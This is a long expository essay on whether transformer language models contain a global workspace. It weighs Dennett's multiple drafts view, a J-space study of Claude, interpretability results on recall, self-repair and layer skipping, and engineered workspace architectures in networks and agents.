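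Dennett and Kinsbourne's alternative is the multiple drafts model, which Dennett also set out in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). Many processes interpret the input in parallel and revise one another's results over hundreds of milliseconds. Once a circuit in the visual system has detected that a spot is moving from left to right, a more central circuit doesn't have to detect it again, and the result can go directly to any process that can use it. Some results fade without a trace, while others affect what a person says, remembers or does next. Asking the person at different times brings out different versions of what happened, none of which is the official one. They compare this to an academic paper that circulates by email. Most of the readers who matter read an early draft and the author keeps revising, so the publication date is a poor guide to when the paper had its effects.

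### The argument from timing

The neuroscientist Ernst Pöppel calculated that light and sound from an event about ten metres away become "centrally available" in the brain at the same time. Light reaches the body first but takes longer to process. He based the figure on how quickly people press a button in response to each. Dennett and Kinsbourne object that a button press happens at the edge of the system. Inside the brain the two signals reach many places, and sound may get to one of them first and light to another. Unless something singles out one of these places as the centre, there is no answer to which signal arrived first.

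They develop the point with an illusion called colour phi. A red spot flashes on a screen, and 200 milliseconds later a green spot flashes a short distance away. People report seeing one spot that moves across and abruptly turns green about halfway. The brain has no information about the second colour until the second flash, so it must produce the intermediate movement and colour change afterwards.

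The brain could seemingly do so in two ways. In the version Dennett and Kinsbourne call Stalinesque, after show trials, the brain holds back the red spot, works out the motion, and passes only the edited sequence on to consciousness. In the Orwellian version, after the ministry in *1984* that rewrites history, the person is briefly conscious of two stationary spots, and the brain then replaces the memory of them with one of a moving spot.

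A reaction-time test would not decide between the two versions. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that people told to press a button as soon as they see red would press it equally fast whether or not a green spot follows. That would be too early if consciousness of the red spot had to wait for the green one, but a defender of the Stalinesque version can answer that an unconscious process triggered the press. Both versions involve the same brain events in the same order and predict the same behaviour and reports. On both, the experience would seem the same to the person having it. They differ only on whether the revision happened before or after the line where information becomes conscious, and Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that no fact about the brain determines where that line is.

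The argument applies only to short intervals. If someone forms a false memory on Monday of seeing a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, everyone can agree that she was not part of Sunday's experience. When the gap between the flashes is longer, people report seeing two spots and say they worked out the motion afterwards.

Critics of Dennett reply that there could be a fact about what someone experienced at a given instant even if no evidence could ever reveal it. The philosopher Richard Rorty, who reviewed *Consciousness Explained* for the London Review of Books, thought that no argument could settle this conflict of intuitions. The objection is much weaker when applied to availability, because whether a process can use some content is a fact about causes and effects that experiments can reveal.

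A similar puzzle can arise in a transformer. Suppose that a model reading about an animal that spins webs represents "insect" at layer 15 and replaces it with "spider" at layer 25, and that one attention head copies "insect" to a later position at layer 20, while the heads that would name the animal are at layer 30. "Insect" was available to one head and not to the others, so it is unclear whether it was ever available to the model. A researcher with access to every number in the model would still have no reason to pick one layer as the point of arrival. Dennett and Kinsbourne thought that the blur would be negligible in a computer because its signals travel so fast. In a transformer, the blur is across layers and positions, so speed doesn't remove it.

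The conclusion depends on Dennett and Kinsbourne's empirical premise that no functional difference between earlier and later processing would justify drawing the line at one point rather than another. Ignition, if it happens, is such a difference, because content that has set off a self-sustaining loop across the brain can do things it couldn't do 100 milliseconds earlier. Ignition takes time, so the line would still be somewhat blurred, but a workspace theorist needs only a fairly rapid change, which the timing argument doesn't rule out.

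### Fame in the brain

Dennett came to think that "multiple drafts" was too weak an image to compete with the theater. In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, Dennett (2001) favored "fame in the brain", a phrase he had been using since the 1990s. People become famous by affecting many other people, not by going to a special place or turning into a special substance. In the same way, a content can stay in the circuit that produced it and become conscious by gaining influence over other circuits. Since fame normally requires an audience of conscious admirers, Dennett also suggested "clout", the kind of influence politicians have.

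Dennett illustrates this with a novelist named Jim, who is about to appear on the cover of *Time*, give a television interview and go on a book tour. The day before it all begins, an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and for a month nobody pays attention to anything else. Jim had everything that normally leads to fame, but he isn't famous, because fame consists of its effects and those didn't happen. Dennett says that consciousness also consists of its effects, so anyone who names some kind of brain activity as the mark of consciousness still has to answer what he calls the Hard Question, "And then what happens?"

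Dennett's article endorses the global neuronal workspace theory rather than offering an alternative to it. It goes through Dehaene and Naccache's summary of the theory and adds what he calls friendly amendments. One is that "top-down" attention has no literal top, since it is the net result of many competing influences. Another is that for content to be conscious is just for it to be widely available, so the availability doesn't cause a further event in which the content becomes conscious. He also accepts that the competition contains thresholds that can lead to very different outcomes, and that a theory must explain how a few contents win while most disappear. In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and colleagues say that J-space representations have exactly the clout that Dennett described.

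So Dennett's argument counts against a finish line but leaves room for a small set of contents with unusually wide influence. It doesn't fit Anthropic's version of the workspace perfectly, because Dennett denies that content has to enter a special medium of representation to become conscious. A shared format looks a little like such a medium, particularly if a model does its first addition in some other form and puts only the result into the J-space. The two views can be reconciled if a direction in the J-space has its status only because many components respond to it. The format would then be how the content becomes famous, in Dennett's sense.

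A second difference is harder to remove. The J-lens finds what a model is disposed to say, and each prompt in the France experiment asked only one question. The results show that "France" could have affected any of four answers, but it may have affected only one in any single run. By Dennett's standard, that makes "France" more like Jim before the earthquake. A workspace theorist can fairly reply that "available" has always meant "could be used". Still, evidence that a content has many possible uses isn't yet evidence that it had many effects on one occasion.

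### Facts looked up in advance

Nanda's Michael Jordan example, in which a model retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which will be needed, comes from research on how models recall facts. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced the process in GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are small and old by current standards. For each model, the study used about 1,200 unfinished sentences, such as "Beats Music is owned by", chosen because the model completed them correctly (here with "Apple").

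They first tested when information reaches the last position, where the model makes its prediction. They blocked attention from that position to the subject's name within a sliding window of layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking it in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, at earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

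Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the subject's position and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens, which for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They measured the share of these tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, and it rose through the layers to nearly half. Deleting what ten consecutive early MLP blocks added to the residual stream reduced this share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to the attention blocks reduced it by less than 30 per cent. So the early MLP blocks gather many facts about the subject at its position before most of them are needed.

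The last step retrieves the one fact needed to complete the sentence. In 68 per cent of the sentences, at least one attention block in GPT-2 added to the last position a vector whose top-ranked token was the model's eventual answer. MLP blocks did this in 31 per cent. The retrieval was spread over many heads. In about 30 per cent of the retrievals in GPT-2, a head's own matrices linked the subject to the answer, and 150 different heads held such links, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Some heads held hundreds of these links, and Geva and colleagues call those heads "knowledge hubs".

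These results are hard to reconcile with a single central component, because the model gathers facts separately for each subject and many heads retrieve them. If anything, though, they support a central stage, because the three steps tend to happen at different depths when the results are averaged over many sentences.

These findings are mixed evidence for a shared format. The logit lens could read many facts at the subject's position in terms of the output vocabulary, which supports Nanda's case for common directions. But when an attention block retrieved the answer, that answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position. The head may have mapped "Beats Music" to "Apple" using its own weights, without picking up "Apple" from that position. That would be a private link between two concepts, as the distributed account predicts. However, the logit lens is inaccurate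 in the middle of a network, so the low rank may partly reflect the method. A Jacobian lens might well rank the answer higher.

Later research made recall look even less uniform. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up, so none has to be sufficient on its own. One may favour things connected with the Colosseum and another may favour names of countries, and only "Italy" gets support from both. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP blocks are important for recall in GPT-type models, but found that Qwen-type models rely more on attention. Where a model stores facts therefore depends partly on its design, and findings about GPT-2 are a poor guide to the Qwen models on which outsiders have been testing the J-lens.

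### Self-repair

Removing a component of a neural network often does no lasting damage. If that component were the only way for information to reach the rest of the network, the damage should last. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a language model as it recalled facts, and measured how much every other layer contributed to the answer. When they removed one attention layer, another contributed more. Training with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, encourages this kind of backup, but the effect appeared in models trained without it.

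Some self-repair is a by-product of how the network normally works. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP blocks tend to lower the score of whichever token is in the lead. If removing a layer weakens that lead, these blocks lower its score by less, which offsets some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identified a second cause. Before the output step, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling makes everything left in it count for more. The paper also found that the repair is usually incomplete and varies a great deal from prompt to prompt. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also describes correction between layers, which suggests that offsetting another layer's contribution may be part of ordinary processing and not only a response to damage.

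Self-repair counts against a single indispensable component. Workspace theorists can easily accept this, because the brain hypothesis already spreads the workspace over millions of neurons, and Anthropic's version consists of directions that many components write to. McGrath and colleagues also found in *The Hydra Effect* that layers are loosely coupled, meaning that removing one changes the behaviour of only a few later ones. This is harder for workspace theorists to explain, because removing a layer should affect more of the later ones if layers constantly broadcast to the whole network.

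The best reply is that removing a layer doesn't necessarily remove a piece of content from the stream. By the middle of a network, several layers may have added "spider", so deleting one layer's contribution leaves the others. Removing the direction that represents "spider" removes them all. Dehaene and colleagues point to an experiment of this kind in Anthropic's study. When the researchers ablated the strongest J-space representations, the model kept most of its basic abilities but lost much of its capacity for flexible reasoning. Any self-repair was not enough to replace those representations.

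### Skipping and swapping layers

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie deleted single blocks from a trained image classifier with 110 layers and found that most deletions hardly affected its accuracy. In an older design without a residual stream, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance.

They explained this by unravelling the network into paths. Call the initial vector h₀ and the functions computed by two successive blocks f₁ and f₂. The output is

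h₂ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀))

If f₂ were linear, the last term would split in two and the output would be the sum of four paths:

h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₀) + f₂(f₁(h₀))

One path skips both blocks, two go through one block each, and one goes through both. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so the image classifier's 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴, about 18 quadrillion. Deleting a block removes half of them and leaves about nine quadrillion. On this reading, the network resembles a large collection of mostly short networks, none of which is essential. Real blocks are not linear, so the paths don't separate this cleanly, but the picture explains why damage builds up gradually as more blocks are deleted.

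Language models behaved similarly. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining, and the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their accuracy at predicting the next token. Disturbing the first and last layers did far more harm. In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), Sun, Pickett and colleagues went further with Llama 2, skipping groups of middle layers, running them in reverse or random order, or running them in parallel and averaging the results. Performance declined, but gradually on many tasks.

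All this is strong evidence against content having to pass through one particular layer. It also makes a central stage unlikely to be a precise sequence in which each layer needs the output of the one before. A central stage could still be a broad band of similar layers, which is roughly what the experiments found between the fragile layers at either end. Lad and colleagues themselves proposed that models process text in four overlapping stages. Wes Gurnee, one of Lad's coauthors, later led the research that claimed to find a workspace in the middle layers.

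The results support the idea of a shared format, since a layer can do useful work in the wrong place only if it can use the vectors it receives there. Sun and colleagues concluded that the middle layers share a common representation space. Replacing all the middle layers with copies of a single one did more damage than any other change, so the layers do different things to representations in the same code. This is quite close to what a workspace theorist would want, but it is weaker than broadcast, because a common code doesn't show that many layers use the same content.

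Sun and colleagues also found that changing the order of the blocks hurt performance more on mathematics and reasoning than on tasks that depend mainly on the meaning of words. This makes sense in terms of paths. In the spider question, suppose that f₁ gets from webs to "spider" and f₂ gets from "spider" to "8". Only the path through both blocks, in that order, performs the inference. Deleting either block leaves half of all paths intact but removes this one. Most words in ordinary text are easier to predict than this answer, so a high average score is little evidence of how well a network handles the problems that Baars expected to require a workspace.

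### Gradual refinement

Another way to read a residual network is as a machine for improving a guess. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, started from the loss, L, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. If a block adds a small vector F(h) to the stream h, then

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∇L(h)

where ∇L(h), the gradient, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the gradient is (2, −1) and the block adds (−0.1, 0.1), the loss changes by −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3, so the guess gets slightly better. In trained image networks, blocks did tend to move the stream in directions that lower the loss. The first few layers mostly built new features, and later ones mostly refined them. A network that worked only in this way would have no step at which the answer arrived.

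Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested something close to this in much newer language models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families, in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* Layers in the second half of these models added much less to the stream than layers in the first half, and skipping them had much less effect on later computation. When the researchers compared shallow and deep models, layers best matched those at the same relative depth, as if the deeper model did the same work in smaller steps. They found no evidence that the models used later layers to combine intermediate results when a question required more steps.

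That last finding conflicts with Anthropic's arithmetic experiment, in which 21, 42 and 49 appeared one after another in Opus 4.5. Differences between the models may explain the conflict. Nanda's team also failed to reproduce the arithmetic result on a Qwen model, and Opus is probably much better at calculating without writing anything down. For now, the evidence that a model builds one result on another inside a single forward pass is clearly stronger for Claude than for open models, and the distributed account remains a serious description of open models.

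Workspace theorists can also reply that the smooth curves this research tends to produce may come from averaging. Suppose the right answer jumps to first place at a single layer in each of 100 prompts, and the jumps are spread evenly over 20 layers. The share of prompts with the right answer in first place then rises by 5 percentage points per layer, although nothing gradual happened in any of them. An average over prompts can't distinguish slow refinement from jumps at different depths. The evidence therefore supports the refinement reading better as an account of how the final prediction improves than as an account of how an intermediate concept such as "spider" comes into use.

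### Two versions of one fact

Some of the best evidence for something like multiple drafts in a language model comes from Anthropic's own study. Dehaene and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello", and "Franc" when asked for the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

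So the model treated the same text as French for some purposes and as Spanish for another, and it would be arbitrary to say which it "really" took the language to be. Dehaene and colleagues count the result in favour of a workspace because, under the theory, routine work bypasses it, and continuing a text is the most routine work a language model does. That is a fair reading, but the writing may also have stayed the same because the Spanish words were still in the passage, and attention heads could copy their patterns without using any summary of what language it was. One edit changed three answers but not the model's continuation of the text, so information about the language reached the output by at least two routes, only one of which went through the representation that the three answers shared.

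## Networks and agents built with a workspace

Some researchers think Claude has no workspace because nobody designed it to have one. On their view, a workspace is a piece of architecture that needs specialised modules, a narrow channel they share and a rule that decides what enters it. The designers of an ordinary transformer supply none of these. Izak Tait, who has built a system with a workspace from several parts, takes this position in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, a reply to Anthropic's study. Tait's main objection is that a workspace has to send its contents back to the units that compete to fill it, which a transformer can't do within a forward pass. Tait would call the J-space a working memory because it holds intermediate results until later layers use them.

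### A bottleneck with a rule for entry

People have been building workspaces since at least the 1990s, when a program called CMattie scheduled university seminars by reading and sending messages (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, *A Case for AI Consciousness*, 2024). Yoshua Bengio brought the idea to modern neural networks with *The Consciousness Prior* (2017). A prior is an assumption that designers build into a learning system before it sees any data. Bengio treated consciousness as a bottleneck that gives priority to relevant information and filters out distractions (*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, 2025).

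In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (2020), VanRullen and Kanai proposed a design for a neural network with a global workspace. Each module represents information in its own format, and a shared space learns to translate between the formats. When attention selects a module, the system copies that module's content into the shared space and from there to all the other modules.

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, turned the general idea into an algorithm and tested it, with Bengio as a co-author. In an ordinary transformer, positions exchange information directly, each with every other. Goyal and colleagues removed these direct exchanges and put a small memory in the middle, divided into a few slots. Each slot is a vector. Let M be a table with one row per slot and R a table with one row for the current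 state of each module. The modules write to the slots by attention:

M ← softmax((M W_Q)(R W_K)ᵀ / √d) R W_V

The queries come from the slots and the keys and values come from the modules (d is the length of a key). What the workspace already holds therefore affects what it takes in next. A gate then mixes the new content with the old, so that a slot can keep something from one layer or time step to the next. Finally, every module i reads from all the slots and adds the result to its own state:

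h_i ← h_i + Σ_j s_ij v_j

where v_j is the value from slot j and s_ij is the weight that module i gives to it.

Goyal and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car. Suppose one module tracks the lane, another steers and a third reacts to loud noises, and that their scores for a single slot are 1, 0 and 2. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The noise module contributes most to the slot's new content, but the other two also contribute. In a stricter version of the algorithm, only the k modules with the highest scores may write. If k is 1, only the noise module writes to the slot, and all three modules then read about the noise.

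### What the slots achieved

In the transformer experiments, the workspace had eight slots. One task was to decide whether three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle. The image consisted of 256 patches, each treated as a module, so ordinary attention required 65,536 comparisons per layer, while writing to the eight slots and reading from them required 4,096. The transformer with a workspace learned faster than the ordinary one and reached higher accuracy.

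On CATER, a set of videos in which a model must predict where a sometimes hidden object ends up, the gain was very small. The two versions of the workspace reached 71.1 and 71.3 per cent accuracy, against 70.8 per cent for all-to-all attention, and these differences are about the size of the margin of error. The transformer received each video as a sequence of only ten items, so the workspace's eight slots were hardly a bottleneck.

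A simulation of bouncing balls gives better evidence that the size of the channel matters. Goyal and colleagues added a workspace to SCOFF, an existing network made of modules, and scored how well it told the balls apart (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). It scored 0.28 when pairs of modules communicated directly. With a workspace, it scored 0.15 with two slots, 0.49 with four, 0.92 with five, 0.89 with eight and 0.35 with ten. A workspace with two slots was therefore worse than none, and widening it to ten removed most of the benefit.

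They also trained a modular network on 36 pairs of Atari games, one game after the other. Adding a workspace raised the median score by 13 per cent on the first game and 11 per cent on the second. Another test, using questions about coloured shapes, checked whether the gain came just from extra processing. A transformer that ran ordinary attention twice in every layer did clearly worse than one with a workspace. Clearing the workspace's slots at each layer slowed learning, so keeping their contents from one layer to the next also helped.

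This is reasonable evidence that a narrow shared channel can be useful, at least in small models on tasks where most of the input is irrelevant. It is weaker as a model of Baars's theory, because in the transformer version every patch of the image goes through the same computations, so the "modules" are not experts with different skills. Researchers are now adding workspaces to larger models too. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) mentions the Global Key-Value Workspace, which was built into pretrained language models.

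### Addition by routing

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, built a network to carry out one operation after another. It adds two numbers and gives the last digit of the sum. An input module reads one of the numbers, an increment module adds 1, and an output module gives the answer. The modules communicate only through a workspace of ten numbers. A router receives the other number and, at each step, sets three gates that sum to one and control which module is connected to the workspace. The router is an LSTM, an older type of network that works through a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of what came before.

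To add 3 to 2, the router opens the input gate, and the workspace holds 2. The router then opens the increment gate three times, and the workspace changes to 3, 4 and then 5. Finally, the router opens the output gate.

At first the researchers built the modules by hand and trained only the router, which learned to solve all 90 possible sums. They then made the task harder by using images of handwritten digits as input. The increment module learned from examples while the researchers set the order of the gates, and then the router learned the order without help. This network was right 90 per cent of the time, though it often went on counting after it had given its answer.

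The comparison with other designs used the hand-built modules again, with some numbers left out of the training. For example, a network that had practised adding numbers from 1 to 7 was tested on adding 9. The workspace network did better than both a plain LSTM and a small transformer in all conditions but one. It took longer to add larger numbers, in proportion to their size, as one would expect if it was counting. The internal states of the other two networks hardly changed over the 20 steps, which suggests that those networks had memorised answers.

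It is hard to say how much of this advantage comes from the workspace, because the researchers gave their network a module that could already add 1, while the LSTM and the transformer had to learn everything from examples. A better control would connect the same three modules directly. The router also uses a very simple rule to control entry to the workspace. It acts on the number it has to add and ignores what the modules and the workspace contain, so an urgent message could not displace a less important one. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen suggest making the gates depend on those contents in future work.

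### A workspace outside the network

A language model might also be one part of a larger system whose workspace is outside the model. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores observations, beliefs and plans as text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent could easily have a global workspace, and that it would then have subjective experience if global workspace theory is true. Their claim about architecture can be assessed separately from their claim about experience.

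Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a text file, the memory stream, that stores all its observations, beliefs and plans. When the agent has to act, a retrieval function ranks the entries by importance, recency and relevance, and the language model (GPT-3.5) receives only the highest-ranked ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this falls short of a workspace because everything enters the memory stream without competition. They also doubt that the agent has separate modules.

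Their remedy is to leave the language model unchanged and divide the file into three modules, one for perceptions, one for beliefs and one for desires and plans, with a central workspace between them. From time to time, a competition function admits the 10 most salient perceptions and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that score highest on the same mixture of importance, relevance and recency. The workspace uses these items to make plans and choose actions, then sends the results back to the belief module and the module for desires and plans.

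Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require competition for entry to the workspace, but they don't think it has to be small. They say that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would not stop being conscious. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers similarly suggests that a system of very high capacity might make a great deal of information available to many subsystems without any special workspace. Whatever this implies about consciousness, it weakens the case for a central location. Baars proposed a central exchange because the experts could not all address each other at once, and a system without that limitation has much less need for one.

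### Six markers

In *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026), which came out in January, six months before the J-space study, Tait compared bare language models with the larger systems around them. He looked for six markers:

- a shared state that several processes can write to and read from
- processes that can use this state without waiting for one another
- a mechanism that selects what enters and holds back the rest
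- a limit on how much can enter at once
- contents that persist and change only in a controlled way
- goals that influence both what enters and what the system does next

Tait rated the evidence for each marker as absent, weak, partial or strong. Bare transformers got "partial" for the first three, "weak" for the capacity limit and "absent" for persistence and goals. With tools and memory added, GPT, Claude and Gemini rose to "weak" or "partial" on persistence and goals. For instance, a model can use the result of a tool call in its next step, and a memory file preserves information between conversations. Five agent designs inspired by workspace theory scored much higher, and two of them, including the one by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, got "strong" on every marker.

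The general pattern is plausible, but the individual ratings are uncertain. Tait worked mainly from published descriptions of the systems and expressed low confidence in several of the ratings for bare models. The deployed DeepSeek system scored lower on the first three markers than a bare transformer, even though it contains a transformer, so the ratings partly reflect how well companies document their products. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's design received its top ratings as a proposal on paper. Tait's own rules also say that repeated calls to one model with different prompts don't count as separate modules unless their roles are really distinct, which is a problem for an agent whose three modules might all rely on the same language model. Tait also points out that the designers of the five agents set out to follow the theory, so the agents' high scores are not evidence that engineers or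 training would arrive at a workspace independently.

### Four conditions

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues reduced global workspace theory to four conditions, which make it easier to see where the designs differ. A system must have specialised modules that can work in parallel. It must have a workspace of limited capacity, with an attention mechanism that selects what enters. The contents of the workspace must be available to all the modules. The selection must depend on the system's current state, so that the system can query one module after another to carry out a complex task.

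| Condition | Network with shared slots | Plain transformer | Agent with three modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel modules | Yes, though in the transformer version they all do the same work | Heads and MLP blocks, some of which specialise in training | Yes on paper, though one language model may do the work of all three |
| Bottleneck and selection | A few slots, which modules compete to fill | No built-in limit on contents and no common rule for entry | 50 items per round, chosen by score |
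| Broadcast to all modules | Yes, after every round of writing | Only to later layers | To two of the three modules |
| State-dependent selection | Yes, because the slots supply the queries | Each head selects by the current state, but only for itself | Yes, through relevance to the current situation |

The agent fails the third condition as written, because nothing goes back to the perception module. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the condition too strict. They argue that adding one module that can send but not receive would hardly turn a conscious system into an unconscious one. It seems fair to count broadcast to most modules as broadcast, but an exception is harder to justify when the agent has only three modules.

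### Why the residual stream is not enough

A plain transformer may seem to meet more of these conditions than the table indicates. All its attention heads and MLP blocks share the residual stream, whose limited number of dimensions looks like a limit on capacity. In his January paper, Tait therefore treats the stream as the best candidate for a workspace in a bare model.

But a block can add whatever it computes to the stream without displacing other content. For example, models keep a running count of the characters in a line of text, which helps them predict where the line will end. This count is in the stream along with "spider" and "France". If being in the stream were enough to be in the workspace, the character count would be as globally available as "France", and so would every private signal that one neuron sends to another. The theory would then no longer distinguish between content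 that the whole system can use and content that serves a single routine.

Attention involves competition, since the weights that a head gives to different positions sum to one. But each head computes its own weights, so "spider" can get little weight in one head and a lot in another, and no result applies to the whole network. Even the softer version of Goyal and colleagues' algorithm differs, because its modules compete for the same few slots and all of them then read the slots' contents.

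### Whether training can supply what the design leaves out

The stream could still contain a workspace. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues call the whole stream a shared memory and claim only that a small part of its contents acts as a workspace. Training would have to create the selection that the architecture lacks, by making some components write in a form that many others can read and some write in forms that few can. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, accepts their result as a partial answer to the worry that nothing in a transformer competes to pass through a bottleneck.

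Dehaene and colleagues are particularly impressed that the J-space emerged in training, unlike the workspace in Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen's network, which was built in by design. They suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to flexible processing that both brains and machines arrive at. If so, a workspace that emerges in an ordinary transformer is better evidence for the theory than any engineered one could be.

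The emergent view is right that a diagram of the architecture can't settle whether a network has a workspace. A transformer has the same architecture before and after training, but it can hardly have a workspace while its weights are random. Building a workspace into a network doesn't guarantee that the network will use it either, since the modules could learn to ignore the slots. Even Goyal and colleagues rely on training for the most important part, a code that all the modules can use. Tait's own standard for strong evidence is that changing the contents of the workspace should change several functions in predictable ways. The experiment that replaced "France" with "China" comes close to meeting that standard.

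In their commentary on Anthropic's study, Butlin, Long and two co-authors call the results highly significant but remain uncertain about parts of the case for a workspace. Their third condition shows one reason for doubt. However a network is trained, its early layers can't use what later layers compute in the same forward pass, so the broadcast can't reach every module. A language agent gets around this by feeding its own text back in as input, but it can return only results it has put into words.

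## One shared store or many separately accessible contents

A language model might make the concepts "spider" and "France" each available to many processes without holding both in a single store. For this reason Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, in their commentary on Anthropic's study, split the claim that Claude has a workspace into three. The weakest claim is that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report, reason with and use flexibly, while most of its representations lack these properties. The second is that the privileged representations form a unified stream, held together by something such as shared machinery. The strongest is that this stream has the structure described by global workspace theory, in which specialised modules all receive the same information.

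A hypothetical case illustrates the difference between a set of separately accessible contents and a single stream. Some representations might be accessible because they are useful for arithmetic, and others because they are useful for creative writing. The two groups might hardly affect each other and might influence the model's reasoning in different ways. Each representation could pass the tests for report and flexible use, but it would be misleading to talk about what "the workspace" contained at a given moment.

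Butlin and his co-authors think Anthropic's experiments strongly support the first claim. They see signs of a unified stream but aren't convinced that one exists, though they think it somewhat likely that further research will find a deep reason why J-space representations have so much in common. The third claim is harder to assess because a transformer may consist of many circuits of very different sizes, with no clear modules. In that case, it isn't obvious what broadcasting to every module would mean.

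They also point out a possible selection effect. The J-lens selects directions that make future words more likely, and such directions probably have large effects inside the network anyway. The wide influence of the J-space could therefore result from how the researchers chose its directions, and each direction could influence the network by a separate route.

### A working memory

Nanda accepts something close to the first claim. He sees overwhelming evidence that models have a "cognitive space" or "working memory" where they keep some intermediate results during a forward pass, and he already suspected this before Anthropic's study. He doesn't feel qualified to judge whether this space is analogous to a global workspace, which he considers the least interesting of the study's claims. Unlike Tait, he doesn't use the term "working memory" to deny that the model has a workspace.

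Nanda's main argument, which the Michael Jordan example illustrated, is that circuits that need to share a concept will come to use one direction for it. This argument applies to each concept separately. The circuits that use "basketball" need a common direction for it, and the circuits that use "seven" need one for "seven", but the two groups don't need any convention in common, and the two concepts don't have to compete for space. A separate convention for each concept would be enough. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect a stream, though it does give good reason to expect a privileged set.

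Operations that apply to almost any concept create some pressure to represent concepts in a similar form. A circuit that helps translate a word into French, or that names whatever the model has been told to think about, has to handle "basketball", "seven" and thousands of other concepts, and it would be easier to build if they all came in a similar form. But concepts can share a form without competing for entry to a small store.

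### Signs of unity

According to Butlin and his co-authors, a unified stream would probably have limited room, and contents would compete to enter it. What was already in the stream would influence what entered next. Contents in the stream would also affect the rest of the network in some ways that contents outside it did not. Shared machinery would be responsible for all this.

The evidence for shared machinery is thin. Gurnee and colleagues found some attention heads that preferentially copy J-space content from one position to another, but each head's score is an average over many directions, so a head might copy content from only part of the J-space. It is also unknown whether content enters the J-space through shared machinery, because there is no account of how it enters.

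There is better evidence that earlier contents shape later ones. When the researchers replaced 21 with 63 in the arithmetic experiment, later steps used the new number. Butlin and his co-authors count this in favour of a stream, but note that it doesn't show a holistic influence, in which everything currently in the store affects what comes next. Getting from 21 to 42 may take only a circuit that doubles numbers, which could work the same way whatever else the model was representing.

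### How much the J-space holds

To estimate how much the J-space contains at one time, Gurnee and colleagues tried to rebuild activations from J-lens directions. They increased the number of directions one at a time and compared each improvement with the improvement from random directions. In the first third of the network, J-lens directions were hardly better than random ones. In the middle layers, they typically stayed better up to about 25 directions. Even then, they explained at most 10 per cent more of the variation in the residual stream than the random directions did.

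The researchers also examined what lies outside the J-space, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into a large dictionary of features. When they excluded features that simply trigger the next word, at most about 15 per cent of the dictionary lined up with the J-space at any layer. One feature outside it represented the loop variable in a program that counts down, and another represented the first digit of a page range in a citation.

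Several of the 25 directions can relate to the same idea. After the model had read only the word "shark", its J-lens list already included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". To better estimate the number of separate ideas, the researchers had the model read lists of 80 words. At each comma, they checked which words from the list ranked in the J-lens top 25 at any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were present, and this number stayed the same as the list went on. Any single layer had only one or two.

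When all the words came from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read only the first few. It was probably representing the whole category through the directions for its members. In another version, the category changed every 20 words. Words from the current category stayed in the J-lens list long after the model had read them, then disappeared within a few words of the change. In one example, a single colour displaced most of the preceding animals.

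This looks like a store that holds roughly one topic. Dehaene and colleagues, who estimate that human working memory holds three or four items, had worried that 25 was too many for a workspace. They suggested that the contents might be better understood as a single "state of mind", and they think the list experiments support this.

Two features of the experiments make the limit less certain. Higher-scoring colour words can push animal words out of the top 25 even if the model represents the animal words as strongly as before. The experiments also measured how much the J-space held while the model was reading, which may be less than it could hold. Attention heads can retrieve an earlier word from the position where it occurred, so the model has little need to carry the whole list forward.

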